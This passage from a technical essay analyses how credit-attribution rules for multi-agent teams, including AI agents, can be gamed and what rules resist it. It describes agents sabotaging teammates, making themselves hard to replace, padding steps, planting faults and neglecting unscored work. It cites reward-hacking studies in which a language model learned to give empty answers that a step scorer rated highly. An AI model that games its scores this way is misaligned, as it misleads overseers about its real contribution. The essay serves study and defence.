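Basteck and Huettner call the Shapley value "immune" to coalitional manipulation, which seems to conflict with the example of A and B. They use the term for two properties, both about a group of agents that changes the game to raise its members' total score.

Weak coalitional monotonicity means that a group cannot gain by lowering its own result, for example by underreporting what its members can do together, while every other group's result stays the same. Reallocation-proofness means that a group cannot gain by shifting credit among its own members, provided the shift does not change the group's total, the results of groups made up of outsiders, or the amount that outsiders add to any part of the manipulating group.

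The earlier advertising example shows why the last condition matters. Email alone scores −10, because customers treat it as spam, and email and display together score 1, so display adds 11 to email. Suppose the managers of search and email credit email alone with 12 more customers, which raises its score to 2. If the joint score of email and display also rises by 12, display still adds 11. If the joint score stays at 1, display adds −1, which is 12 less than before. Display arrives after email and before search in one of the six possible orders, so it loses 12/6 = 2, and the managers gain that amount.

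Basteck and Huettner also consider a stronger condition that would rule this out. Under it, a group of manipulators cannot gain by any change that preserves the results of all groups of outsiders and of all groups containing every manipulator. They prove that with three or more agents, equal division is the only symmetric and efficient rule that satisfies this condition.

The proof starts with everyone except one agent, i, manipulating together. The condition fixes the manipulators' total score, and since all scores sum to v(N), it fixes i's score too. So i's score can depend only on three numbers that the manipulators have to preserve: v(i), the result of everyone but i, and v(N). We can construct another game with the same three numbers, in which a group's result depends only on its size. All agents are interchangeable in that game, so each scores v(N)/n. Agent i must therefore score v(N)/n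 in the original game too, and the same argument works for every agent.

The Shapley value satisfies only the weaker condition. Basteck and Huettner's main theorem is that, except in teams of two, it is the only symmetric and efficient rule that gives null players nothing and has both immunity properties. The sabotage example is consistent with this theorem because both properties assume that outsiders' results stay the same. When A manipulates alone, B is an outsider and v(B) changes. Basteck and Huettner note that the Shapley value remains open to manipulations that change what a group achieves jointly with outsiders.

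Weak coalitional monotonicity, the immunity property that stops B from profiting by pretending to be weak, also helps to explain A's gain. Under the Shapley value, B's score falls whenever v(B) falls and nothing else changes. Because the two scores sum to v(AB), A gains what B loses. This happens whether B understated its own ability or A damaged it, since the values of v are the same in both cases.

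### A baseline that the agent cannot move

Leave-one-out scoring uses the result of the team without the scored agent as the baseline. If the agent's actions cannot change the baseline, its score rises and falls by as much as the team's result, so the agent cannot gain by sabotaging the team. If the operator had measured v(B) = 6 before A touched the shared module and had kept that figure, the rewrite would have lowered A's score from 12 − 6 = 6 to 11 − 6 = 5.

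Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call a system "factored" if a change in one agent's behaviour raises that agent's own score exactly when it raises the team's result. Any score equal to the team's result minus a term that ignores the agent's own move has this property, as *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* points out. Such scores are called difference rewards. In the best-known version, the subtracted term is the team's result recalculated with the agent's move set to a fixed value. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, the property holds whichever value the designer picks. An operator can therefore replace the agent with nothing or with a weak default agent, and the choice changes the size of the score but not the incentive.

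Wolpert and colleagues tested this with 168 simulated agents that each picked one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night was worth most to the system when six agents came, and it lost value as more came. The researchers tried three rewards. In the first, every agent received the value of the whole week. In the second, each night's visitors split that night's value equally. The third was a difference reward, the week's value minus what it would have been if the agent had stayed away.

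If each night counts equally and six agents are already at the bar, a seventh lowers the night's value by about 0.03. Its difference reward is therefore about −0.03, but an equal share of the night's value would give it 0.31, so under equal sharing it comes anyway. In a typical week late in training, the system's total value was 13.05 with the difference reward, 6.01 with the shared weekly value and 3.25 with equal division of each night. The shared weekly value also gives the right incentive, and it eventually led to the best outcome, but it took more than 30 times as long as the difference reward because each agent's effect was hard to distinguish from those of 167 others. The experiment supports the difference reward as a training signal. It does not test resistance to sabotage, because an agent at the bar can crowd the others but cannot damage their abilities.

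The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, which economists use in auctions and other collective choices, relies on the same condition. Each agent reports how much it values every possible outcome, and the operator picks the outcome with the highest total. Each agent then pays the amount by which its presence lowers the total for everyone else. This leaves the agent with the total value for all agents minus the total that the others would have had without it. The agent's report cannot change the second total, so the agent gains nothing by lying.

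Suppose a machine is worth 10 to A and 7 to B. If A reports any value above 7, it gets the machine, pays 7 and gains 3. But if A first ruins B's project, so that the machine is worth only 2 to B, A pays 2 and gains 8. The payment gives A no reason to lie about its own value, but A can still profit by reducing B's.

With v(B) held fixed, the rewrite would lower A's Shapley value from 5 to (4 + 11 − 6)/2 = 4.5. But A can still raise its Shapley value by increasing v(A), even if this doesn't help the team. If A learns to do B's job, so that it passes 8 tests alone and the pair still passes 12, its Shapley value rises from 5 to 7, while its leave-one-out score stays at 6.

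### Effects that outlast the action

Measuring the baseline before the agent acts works for a single job, but many teams do a series of jobs with the same files, tools and memory. What an agent does in one job therefore changes the baseline for the next.

Suppose A and B do two jobs like the one above, and the operator measures v(B) at the start of each. If A is honest, its leave-one-out score is 6 on each job, 12 in total. If A rewrites the module during the first job, it scores 11 − 6 = 5 on that job and 11 − 2 = 9 on the second, 14 in total, while the team passes 22 tests instead of 24. The rewrite lowers A's score by one on the first job and raises it by three on every later job. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* distinguishes a reward, which reflects the system at one moment, from a utility, which can depend on an agent's whole history. Within each job, A's reward rises and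 falls with the team's result, but the rewrite increases A's total reward over the two jobs while reducing the team's total.

This problem can arise even within one job if agents act in turn. Suppose A tells B that it will write the parser, the part of the program that reads the input, so B doesn't write one. If the scorer deletes A's work but keeps B's, the program fails because it has no parser. A's message has lowered the baseline A is scored against. *COSAC* (2026), a method for training agents that act in sequence, avoids this by letting the baseline depend only on what other agents did before the scored agent's turn. It compares the team's expected reward after the agent's choice with the expected reward if the agent had chosen again according to its usual behaviour. This suits training, which aims to find the choices that were better than the agent's usual ones. The score can't be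 used to set pay, because it averages zero over the agent's usual behaviour, however valuable the agent is.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) trains two language models, a Thinker that writes an analysis and a Solver that answers the question. The Thinker's credit is the pair's reward minus the Solver's reward when it answers without seeing the analysis. The Thinker can't affect this baseline on the question being scored. But training changes the models over many questions, and even if neither model intends it, the Solver may learn to rely on the analysis and get worse at answering without it. That would raise the Thinker's credit without any improvement in the pair's answers.

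Wolpert and colleagues give a general solution based on an agent's effect set, which is everything in the system, at any later time, that would change if the agent's starting state changed. They prove that the system is factored if the baseline sets the agent's entire effect set to a fixed value. In the two-job example, the operator would have to blank out A's work and any of B's work that the rewrite affected. To do this, the operator only needs to know what A influenced, not how B would have behaved without A.

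But agents in a team that shares files and messages influence almost everything. If the effect set covers nearly the whole system, the baseline is nearly constant, and each agent's score is close to the full team result. Sabotage still doesn't raise an agent's score, but the score no longer shows who contributed what. Wolpert and colleagues prove that their score gives an agent a clearer signal than the full team result when the effect set is a small part of the system. In the bar experiment, they limited each agent's effect set to its own choices, because the agents affected each other only slightly through crowding.

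An operator can also rerun the whole job without A, starting from the original files and with a B that has never worked with A. This restores v(B) = 6 whatever A did during the run. It takes a full rerun for each agent, and it is less useful for a team whose value lies in what it has accumulated. Suppose A and B have built up a year of notes. B without the notes is much weaker than the B that would remain if A left, but if B keeps them, the baseline includes any damage A did to them.

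### Indispensable people in firms

Economists have studied this problem in firms. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, model people who first decide how much to invest in their own skills and later divide the proceeds according to the Shapley value. They assume that no contract can fix the investments or the division in advance.

In their introductory example, a chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine for which a tycoon would pay 240, but only aboard a particular yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the tycoon to agree. The three would split the 240 equally, so the chef would get only 80 and doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef and the tycoon can hire another skipper and split the 240 between them. The chef then gets 120, which is enough to justify learning the cuisine. The skipper's skills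 are easy to replace in both cases, but owning the yacht would get him a third of the 240 because he could keep the others off it. An agent that holds the only password to a team's database would have the same kind of power.

Hart and Moore prove that everyone in their model invests too little, because part of what each person's skill adds goes to others in the bargaining. The proof assumes that a person's investment affects only the groups that include that person, so A cannot change v(B), and sabotage and entrenchment cannot arise. It also assumes that a skill is worth at least as much in a larger group as in a smaller one. Without that assumption, they note, people may invest too much. The assumption fails when A learns B's job. The skill adds 4 tests when A is alone and none when B is there, so A's Shapley value rises by 2. If learning the job takes effort worth one test to A, A will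 learn it, even though the team gains nothing.

Shleifer and Vishny drop the assumption that an investment affects only groups containing the investor. Their manager invests the firm's money in plants, contracts and acquisitions, which stay with the firm when he leaves. His pay depends on how much more the firm earns under him than it would under the best available replacement. The firm has already spent the money by the time the board negotiates his pay, so the cost of the investment doesn't affect the comparison.

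Let a be the manager's ability, a′ the replacement's lower ability, I the investment, p the cost of each unit of investment, and R(I) the revenue per unit of ability, which rises with I at a diminishing rate. The firm is worth aR(I) − pI before pay, and the manager's pay rises with (a − a′)R(I). At the investment that maximises the firm's value, a small further increase costs the firm almost nothing but still widens the gap between the revenue the manager and the replacement would produce, so the manager invests more. In the model, only his own shares in the firm limit this overinvestment.

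Suppose R(I) is twice the square root of I, with a = 3, a′ = 2 and p = 1. The manager owns 10% of the firm and is paid 10% of the gap. The firm's value is highest, at 9, when it invests 9, and the manager's pay is then 0.60. The manager does best for himself when the firm invests 15.2, which lowers its value to 8.19 and raises his pay to 0.78. The firm loses 0.81 in value so that he can earn 0.18 more. Shleifer and Vishny also conclude, in general terms, that the extra pay may be small compared with the waste it causes.

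Hart and Moore's chef pays for his own training and invests too little, while Shleifer and Vishny's manager spends the shareholders' money and invests too much. An agent that uses the operator's computing budget and shared files is more like the manager, unless the rule deducts that use from its score.

A manager can also make himself hard to replace through relationships. Shleifer and Vishny mention that Steven Spielberg threatened to stop making films with Warner if its chief executive, his friend Steve Ross, left the company. They use such ties to explain how a firm's share price can jump when an executive dies suddenly, even though firing him would have hurt shareholders. A fired executive can take loyal customers and employees with him. If he dies, the firm probably keeps many of them and no longer pays his salary. The value of the team without him therefore depends on how he leaves.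 Similarly, a scorer who removes an agent from a team has to decide what else to remove with it.

Shleifer and Vishny cite evidence, consistent with their model, that managers with small shareholdings make acquisitions that reduce their firm's value. They admit that it would be extremely difficult to rule out a simpler explanation, that managers make these investments because they enjoy them. The two explanations call for different remedies, since changing how a firm calculates pay would not stop managers who invest for enjoyment.

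The remedies they discuss mostly limit what a manager can invest in. Head offices give divisions fixed investment budgets and demand returns above the cost of capital, which blocks some entrenching projects along with some good ones. A board can also choose a chief executive whose own interests lead him to invest profitably. It can promise him generous severance pay or protect him from competition for the job. He then loses less if a replacement could do the job equally well, so he has less reason to make himself hard to replace.

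## Moving effort onto the work that is scored

An agent that uses one name and doesn't interfere with its teammates can still raise its score by spending more of its time on work the scorer sees.

### One agent, two kinds of work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic model of this problem. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop what the tests don't measure, such as encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

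Suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between scored work, such as writing code that passes tests, and unscored help, such as reviewing a teammate's code. If it spends s hours on scored work and h hours on help, the team's value is √s + √h, so each extra hour of either kind adds less than the one before. The best split is five hours of each, which is worth √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47. If the agent cares only about its score, √s, it spends all ten hours on scored work. The team's value then falls to 3.16, a loss of 29%, while the agent's score rises from 2.24 to 3.16, a manipulation gain of 3.16/2.24 ≈ 1.41.

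Most agents will care about the whole job to some extent, or behave as if they did. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI agents that weigh each kind of work by a mixture of its true value and the evaluator's reward for it. Unscored work earns no reward, so the agent always gives it too little weight relative to scored work. In the ten-hour example, this is equivalent to an agent that cares about the team's value and also receives a bonus b for each unit of its score. That agent spends (1 + b)² hours on scored work for every hour of help.

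| Bonus | Scored hours | Hours of help | Agent's score | Team's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 3.10 | 3.72 |
| Agent cares only about the bonus | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Raising the bonus from 1 to 4 increases the score by 0.27 but reduces the team's value by 0.52. An operator who watches only the score would think the larger bonus had worked.

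Wang and Huang prove that unscored work gets less than its best share of effort however weak the reward is, as long as the agent responds to the reward at all. Their theorem does not give the size of the resulting loss, and they report no experiments. The loss could be small if the unscored work matters little, or if effort on the scored work also improves the unscored work.

They also argue that the unscored part grows as agents get more tools, because an evaluator has to check each tool and each pair of tools that an agent might combine. If every pair matters, ten tools need 10 + 45 = 55 checks and twenty need 210. An evaluator that can run five checks per tool covers 91% of the checks with ten tools and 48% with twenty. These percentages treat all checks as equally important. If most pairs hardly matter, the evaluator can skip them and miss little.

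### When weak incentives are best

In the ten-hour example, a bonus can only move effort from one kind of work to the other. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, it can also make the agent work longer. The model assumes that people will do some work for a fixed wage and will divide it as the employer asks, because they don't mind how they divide it. Suppose an agent works ten hours on these terms, five on each kind. If the employer adds even a tiny bonus for scored work, the agent puts every hour into scored work. It would then have to work 20 hours to bring the team's value back to 4.47, and the employer would have to pay for the extra ten.

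The result is worse if the team needs both kinds of work. If its value is √(s × h), where s is hours of scored work and h is hours of help, ten hours split evenly produce 5, and scored hours without help produce nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract of the kind they study is then a fixed wage, even if the agent doesn't mind risk, and a more accurate score doesn't change this.

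They also give a formula for less extreme cases, in which the agent does some unscored work without a bonus. Let B₁ and B₂ be the employer's gains per extra unit of scored and unscored effort, respectively, and let k be the amount of unscored effort the agent drops for each unit of scored effort it adds. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the best bonus rate is B₁ − kB₂. With B₁ and B₂ both equal to 1, the rate is 0.4 when k is 0.6, and zero when k is 1. If scored work makes the unscored work easier, k is negative and the best rate is higher than B₁. For an agent that dislikes risk, random error in the score lowers the best rate.

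Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this reasoning to teams. They consider it dangerous to reward individual projects when people also spend time on joint work and nobody can tell who contributed what to it. One remedy they propose is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another. For example, one agent could write code for a large bonus while another reviews it for a fixed wage, so the bonus would not draw anyone away from reviewing. This is less useful for help that only the coding agent can give, such as explaining the code to the reviewer.

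### Help that contribution rules do not credit

An operator could try to include all the unscored work in the team value function. This would remove a lone agent's reason to neglect that work, but in a team, the leave-one-out score and the Shapley value would still give too little credit for some kinds of help.

Suppose A in the running example has a spare hour and three ways to use it, each of which lets the pair pass one more test.

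| How A uses the hour | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | A's leave-one-out score | A's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| Improves its own code | 5 | 6 | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| Makes the two parts fit together better | 4 | 6 | 13 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Teaches B | 4 | 7 | 13 | 6 | 5 |

Teaching B earns A no credit, because B can now pass the extra test without A. A would get more credit for improving its own code to pass one more test than for teaching B to pass three more. The incentive to sabotage B has the same cause, since a rule that credits A for lowering v(B) also penalizes A for raising it. If the operator measures v(B) with a copy of B that has never worked with A, v(B) stays at 6. The lesson then raises A's Shapley value to 5.5 and its leave-one-out score to 7.

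### Why the team's result is not enough

Equal division would give A half a test of credit for any of these uses of the hour, so A would have no reason to prefer one over another. But A would also have less reason to work. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies this free-rider problem.

Suppose two agents each add one unit of value per unit of effort, and e units of effort cost an agent e²/2. Net value is highest when each agent supplies one unit, because the marginal cost of effort then equals its marginal value. The team produces 2 at a total cost of 1, for a net value of 1. But an agent that receives half the result gains only 0.5 from each extra unit of effort, so it stops at e = 0.5, and the team's net value falls to 0.75. With ten agents sharing the result equally, each stops at 0.1, and the net value is 0.95 instead of 5.

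Other ways of sharing the result have the same problem. Suppose the team is working as hard as it should, and one agent slacks slightly, so the result falls by one cent. The agent saves about one cent of effort, so it will slack unless its pay also falls by a cent. The operator sees only the result and can't tell who slacked, so every agent's pay would have to fall by a cent. But if the shares always add up to the result, they can fall by only one cent in total. So a rule that divides up the joint result using no other information can't give every member the full incentive.

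Holmstrom proposes dropping the requirement that the shares add up to the result. For example, the operator could cut every agent's pay by the full shortfall and keep the difference. In practice, though, all the team members would rather share the money after a shortfall than see the operator keep it. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, adds that such contracts do not generally produce the best effort when agents dislike risk.

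An operator can also measure several parts of the result separately. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that, with enough parts, a rule can usually divide the whole result among the agents and still give them the right incentives. The number of parts must exceed the total number of choices the agents make, divided by one less than the number of agents. Three agents that each choose only how hard to work need more than 3/2 parts, so at least two. If each agent also chooses how to divide its effort between two kinds of work, they need more than 6/2 parts, so at least four.

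Evaluators therefore have a good reason to look for individual scores. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), explains the informativeness principle, under which an extra signal improves a contract whenever it adds information about what the agent did, even if the signal is very noisy. But the principle comes from a model with only one kind of effort. With two kinds, it can be better to ignore an accurate score for one of them, as in the job that needed both scored work and help. Replacing a team score with individual scores may reduce free riding but cause agents to neglect unscored work.

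### Credit for each step

One way to score individuals is to have a reviewer give one point for each approved step of their work. An agent that submits a parser as one step earns one point, but submitting the same parser as three steps earns it three. This is a false-name split applied to work instead of agents. Language models have padded their steps this way in training, and mining pools, which pay members for partial work, have a related problem.

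If each point has a fixed value, the gain from splitting has no upper limit. A fixed budget limits the gain, but the gain then comes out of teammates' shares. If A and B submit one step each, each gets half the budget. If A submits k steps, it gets k/(k+1) of the budget, the same share that a seller with k copies of its data gets in a market with one identical rival.

To remove the gain from padding, an operator can base credit on the change in a progress measure, written Φ. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studies this method in reinforcement learning, where designers often add intermediate rewards to speed up learning. Suppose Φ is the number of tests the program passes, and it goes from 0 to 3, then 8, then 12. The three steps earn 3, 5 and 4, which is the same total as a single step from 0 to 12. A step that leaves Φ unchanged earns 0, and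 breaking two tests and then fixing them earns −2 and then +2. The intermediate values cancel, so the total is always Φ at the end minus Φ at the start.

In reinforcement learning, later rewards usually count for less, by a factor γ per step, and the credit for a step is γΦ(after) − Φ(before). Padding the work with idle steps therefore loses credit. If γ = 0.9 and Φ is the number of tests passed, an idle step when the program passes 12 tests earns 10.8 − 12 = −1.2. Ng and colleagues prove that adding such credit to the original reward does not change which behaviour is best. They also prove that no other kind of added reward guarantees this unless the designer knows more about the environment.

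This guarantee applies when the operator adds step credit to a reward for the true result. If the step credit is the whole reward, the agent will try to maximize the final value of Φ. Work that Φ leaves out is then unscored, so the agent has the same reason to neglect it as in the ten-hour example.

### How agents can get around progress credit

Operators who dislike negative scores may replace them with zero, but then the credits no longer cancel. An agent that breaks two tests and fixes them earns 0 and then +2. If it does this six times, it earns 12 points, as much as for writing the whole program. A well-known example is a program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles because it earned reward for moving towards the goal and lost nothing for moving away. Ng and colleagues show that some failures of this kind come from rewards that are not changes in a progress measure.

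In a team, the credits cancel over the whole sequence of steps but not over each agent's own steps. If agent A writes a parser that passes no tests by itself, and agent B then writes a short function that makes all 12 tests pass, A gets 0 points and B gets 12. Each agent would therefore rather finish work that a teammate has prepared than do the preparation. An agent can also plant a fault that appears only on a teammate's turn. If A's code makes two tests fail when B next saves its work, B loses 2 points and A earns 2 for the repair, although the team's total is still correct.

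A better progress measure can fix the parser problem. Suppose Φ is the number of tests the operator expects the finished program to pass, and it is 6 at the start, 10 after A writes the parser and 12 after B writes its function. A then earns 4 and B earns 2. Ng and colleagues give methods for building progress measures from subgoals, and a finished parser could be one such subgoal. But the final result is harder to estimate than passed tests are to count, and A loses credit for planting a fault only if the estimate falls when A plants it.

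### Adding, averaging or taking the minimum

Often an operator has no measure of progress, only a judge that scores each step separately. Whether padding raises the combined score then depends on how the operator combines the step scores. Suppose the judge scores three steps 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and gives each piece of a split step the same score as the whole.

| Method | Honest | Best step split into three | Weakest step split into three | Weakest step left out |
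|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.1 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

If an agent's credit is the sum of its step scores, even a poor extra step adds credit as long as its score is positive. If credit is the average, an extra step helps only if it scores above the current average, so an agent gains by splitting its best work into more steps and combining its worst into fewer. If credit is the minimum, extra steps never help, but leaving out the weakest step raises the score to that of the next-weakest, provided the judge doesn't notice the gap.

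Scoring by the minimum also discourages honest agents from showing their work in detail. Suppose the judge wrongly gives a low score to one sound step in ten. Then 27% of three-step answers and 65% of ten-step answers would get at least one low score.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared adding up the scores for each step of an answer with using the minimum score, when training language models to solve mathematics problems. A second model, called a process reward model, scored the steps. With summed scores, training collapsed after 25 rounds. By round 80, one model's average accuracy on five benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% before training to about 30%. In the example the paper analyses, the steps that planned a solution scored well, and some of the steps that carried it out contained errors. Adding the scores therefore encouraged the model to plan without solving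 anything. With a method that approximates the minimum, the best version of the same model reached 49.3%.

Another adjustment reduced each step's score by the average step score of the model's other answers to the same question. If two answers had the same total score, the one with more steps lost more. The model eventually learned to write its whole answer as one very long step, which defeated the purpose of scoring steps.

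The minimum only delayed such failures. After about 270 rounds, the model began to give empty or irrelevant answers, such as "Thank you." The scorer rated each step without access to later steps, so it gave these answers high scores. Such answers are an extreme case of leaving out the weak steps. Training was more stable when Cheng and colleagues also rewarded correct final answers on a tenth of the problems, and the best version reached 53.3%. These experiments used one model working alone, so they tested how steps are scored but not how credit is divided among agents.

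## Which attribution rules resist, and what they give up

No rule that divides the whole team result and gives symmetric agents equal scores can stop every false-name split. To stop them all, an operator has to assign scores that add up to more or less than the full result, score symmetric agents differently, or use information that the team value function doesn't contain. Researchers have proposed rules of each kind, but most stop only one or two manipulations.

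### Scoring resources instead of accounts

An operator can compute a Shapley value for each skill and pay each account for the skills it declares. Yokoo and colleagues prove that this removes any gain from splitting, merging or both, whatever formula the operator applies to the skills. A skill's score doesn't depend on which account declared it, so an owner who moves skills between their accounts receives the same total.

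Lee and colleagues apply the same idea to data markets. Their Faithful Group Shapley Value gives each provider the sum of the Shapley values of its individual examples. They prove that it is the only rule that meets five conditions. Four of these adapt Shapley's conditions to groups of examples, and the fifth, faithfulness, requires that a provider's score stay the same however the other providers divide up their data.

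Only one rule is left, and it gives each provider the sum of the Shapley values of its examples. When every example has a different owner, Shapley's theorem fixes every score. If one provider instead owns several examples and everyone else still owns one, the other providers' scores can't change, by faithfulness. All scores must add up to the team's result, so the large provider gets what remains, which is the sum of the Shapley values of its own examples. By faithfulness, its score stays the same however the others group their examples.

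When files are scored instead of agents, Shapley's conditions no longer hold between agents. Suppose a job needs any two of three files, and A owns two of them while B owns one. A can do the job alone and B adds nothing to any team, so their Shapley values are 1 and 0. Scoring by file gives each file 1/3, so B gets a third of the credit. Lee and colleagues accept this because B's file would be useful to someone who held only one of A's.

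Scoring resources also does not prevent several manipulations. An owner can still gain by hiding a skill, as in the earlier example. It can also still copy a resource, because two listings of the same file count as two resources. Lee and colleagues treat copying as a separate attack. Sabotage still works, because A and B in the running example hold one resource each, so their scores are ordinary Shapley values.

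The operator must also decide what counts as one resource. If A can present its half of the program as two modules that don't run without each other, its score rises from 5 to 5.33, just as it did when A registered twice. An agent's ability to write code has no natural unit comparable to the example in a dataset, and even a data provider could split one document into two.

Scoring single examples also takes a lot of computation, because each evaluation of v means training a model on a subset of the data. If the operator estimates every example's value separately and adds them up, the number of evaluations needed for a given accuracy grows roughly with the square of the dataset's size. Lee and colleagues' algorithm estimates a provider's total directly, and the number of evaluations it needs grows only slightly faster than the dataset. The Shapley value also gives small training sets as much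 weight as large ones, although a language model trained on a handful of examples has no meaningful performance. If the operator gives small sets less weight, the rule no longer meets the five conditions.

### Changing the weights

An operator can instead continue to score accounts but change the weight given to each group size. Han and colleagues work out which weights stop replication. They assume diminishing returns, meaning that an agent adds no more to a group than to any smaller group within it. They also assume that a copy adds nothing to a group that already holds the original or another copy.

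Suppose an agent in a team of three adds 3 on its own, 2 on average to one teammate, and 1 to both teammates together. The Shapley value weights each of these by 1/3, so the agent scores 2. If the agent enters under two accounts, each account adds something only when the other is absent. The weights summed over both accounts are then 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The agent's total score rises to 2.33 because copying shifts weight towards small groups, where the agent adds the most.

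Han and colleagues give an exact condition for this. For each group size, they add up the weight that all the agent's accounts together put on groups of teammates of that size or smaller. Copying never benefits the agent, in any game of this kind, if and only if none of these sums ever rises above its original level as the agent adds copies.

| Accounts | Shapley value | Raw Banzhaf value | Robust Shapley value | Leave-one-out |
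|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.60 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0 |

The Shapley value fails the condition because the agent's total keeps rising with each copy and approaches 3, the amount it could achieve alone. Leave-one-out meets the condition because every copy is redundant. But it gives zero to two honest sellers who hold the same data, so a seller could reduce a rival's score to zero by acquiring a copy of the rival's file.

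Under the raw Banzhaf value, m identical accounts together score m/2ᵐ⁻¹ times the honest score. The total is unchanged with two accounts and falls towards zero as more are added. Because this factor is the same for every group size, the result holds for any agent with a positive honest score, whether or not returns diminish.

Han and colleagues built the robust Shapley value to meet their condition. It keeps the Shapley weights for middle-sized and large groups, and caps the weight of each smaller group at the weight of a middle-sized one. As a result, it gives too little credit for independent work. If each agent's work is worth 1 whoever else is present, each agent scores 5/6 in a team of three and about 0.70 in a team of ten.

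The cap also doesn't stop agents from gaining by splitting into pieces the team needs. In a job that needs everyone, only the weight on the largest group counts, and the robust Shapley value leaves that weight unchanged. A can therefore still raise its share from 1/2 to 2/3 by splitting in two.

Exact copies are easy to spot, so a manipulator may add noise to them. Han and colleagues show that this gains little if the noisy copies remain close substitutes. If a noisy copy adds at most ε to a group that already contains another, m noisy copies together receive at most mε more credit than m exact ones. With ten copies and ε = 0.01, the extra credit is at most 0.1.

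### Where the Banzhaf value stops working

Under the raw Banzhaf value, if any two agents merge into one, the merged agent's score equals the sum of their separate scores, so splitting an agent in two doesn't change its total score. The game theorist Ehud Lehrer identified this property. Han and colleagues list it as one of the four conditions that together single out the raw Banzhaf value. The other three are Shapley's conditions apart from efficiency.

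The property covers mergers of two agents at a time. When three agents merge one after another, the first merger changes the third agent's score, so the total for all three can change. Suppose a job needs four agents, and each has a raw Banzhaf value of 1/8. If three of them pose as one, the job needs two agents and the merged account scores 1/2, up from the three agents' combined 3/8.

An agent can also raise its total raw Banzhaf value by splitting into three accounts. Suppose a job needs A and B, and A contributes a password. A uses a standard cryptographic method to divide the password among three accounts so that any two can rebuild it. Each account makes the difference when B and exactly one of A's other accounts are present, which happens in 2 of the 8 possible groups of the other participants. Each account therefore scores 1/4, and A's total rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The raw Banzhaf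 value prevents gains from copying and two-way splits, but not from all splits.

An operator with a fixed sum to pay out will want to rescale the raw scores, and rescaling can bring back the gain from copying or splitting. If A copies its file in the market with one identical rival, A's raw total stays at 1/2 while the rival's score falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The raw scores now sum to 3/4, so rescaling gives A 2/3, the same share as under the Shapley value. In the running example, splitting A in two leaves its raw score at 5 and lowers B's from 7 to 6.5, so rescaling to 12 tests gives A 5.22.

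Rescaling multiplies every raw score by the team's result divided by the sum of the raw scores. A manipulator who can shrink that sum raises the multiplier, even if its own raw score stays the same. Burnat and Davidson prove a limit on the gain after rescaling, but only for manipulations that change the raw sum by a known, limited amount and keep that sum well away from zero.

### Grouping suspected duplicates before scoring

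Copying raises an agent's score because the rule counts each copy as a separate contribution. Burnat and Davidson propose to find the copies, count each set as one contribution, and then compute scores. They call the result a quotient semivalue.

The operator divides the submissions into units, such as examples, documents or files. It then compares the units using whatever evidence it has, such as matching file hashes, similar embeddings (lists of numbers that a model computes to represent content), licence data or timestamps. It links any two units that look like the same thing, and the resulting network is the evidence graph. Units connected directly or through other units form a cluster.

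Next, the operator replaces each cluster with a representative. This can be one copy of each duplicate, a fixed number of units, all the units with a fixed total weight in training, or only the units from a trusted original source. This stops copies from gaining extra influence when the operator trains models to compute v. The operator then computes a Shapley value or another semivalue with the clusters as players, and divides each cluster's score among the accounts that contributed to the cluster.

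Burnat and Davidson prove that a manipulator gains exactly nothing if the manipulation leaves the clusters and their representatives unchanged and if, within every cluster, the manipulator's accounts together get the share that its one honest account would have got. Each cluster's score and the manipulator's share of it then stay the same, so the manipulator's total does too. This holds for any semivalue.

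The condition on shares is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose A and B honestly hold the same file. The operator puts both copies in one cluster worth 1 and divides the score equally among the accounts, so each gets 1/2. If A registers a second account with the same file, it holds two of the three accounts and gets 2/3, the same as it would get without clustering.

Dividing by the number of distinct units each account contributed fixes this only if the operator has a rule for deciding who owns a file that several accounts submitted. The operator can't determine ownership from the data, because one owner with two identical accounts sends the same submissions as two owners with one account each.

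When the conditions fail, Burnat and Davidson bound the change in the manipulator's score by the sum of four errors.

- Allocation leakage: the manipulator's accounts get a larger share of a cluster than the honest account did.
- Escaped mass: some of its copies look different enough to form new clusters, which earn scores of their own.
- Drift: the manipulation changes the scores of the clusters that were there before.
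- Estimation error: the operator estimates the scores from a sample of groups.

Suppose a provider owns half of a cluster worth 0.30, so its honest score is 0.15. It then adds accounts and noisy copies, which raise its share of the cluster to 2/3, lower the cluster's score to 0.27, and put one copy in a new cluster worth 0.04. The leakage is (2/3 − 1/2) × 0.27 = 0.045, the escaped mass is 0.04 and the drift is 0.03. If there are five clusters and each estimate is off by at most 0.005, the estimation error term is 2 × 5 × 0.005 = 0.05. The four terms add up to a bound of 0.165, more than the whole honest score, while the true gain is 0.07 apart from estimation error. The bound shows an operator how manipulation can raise a score, but it will often be too loose to guarantee much.

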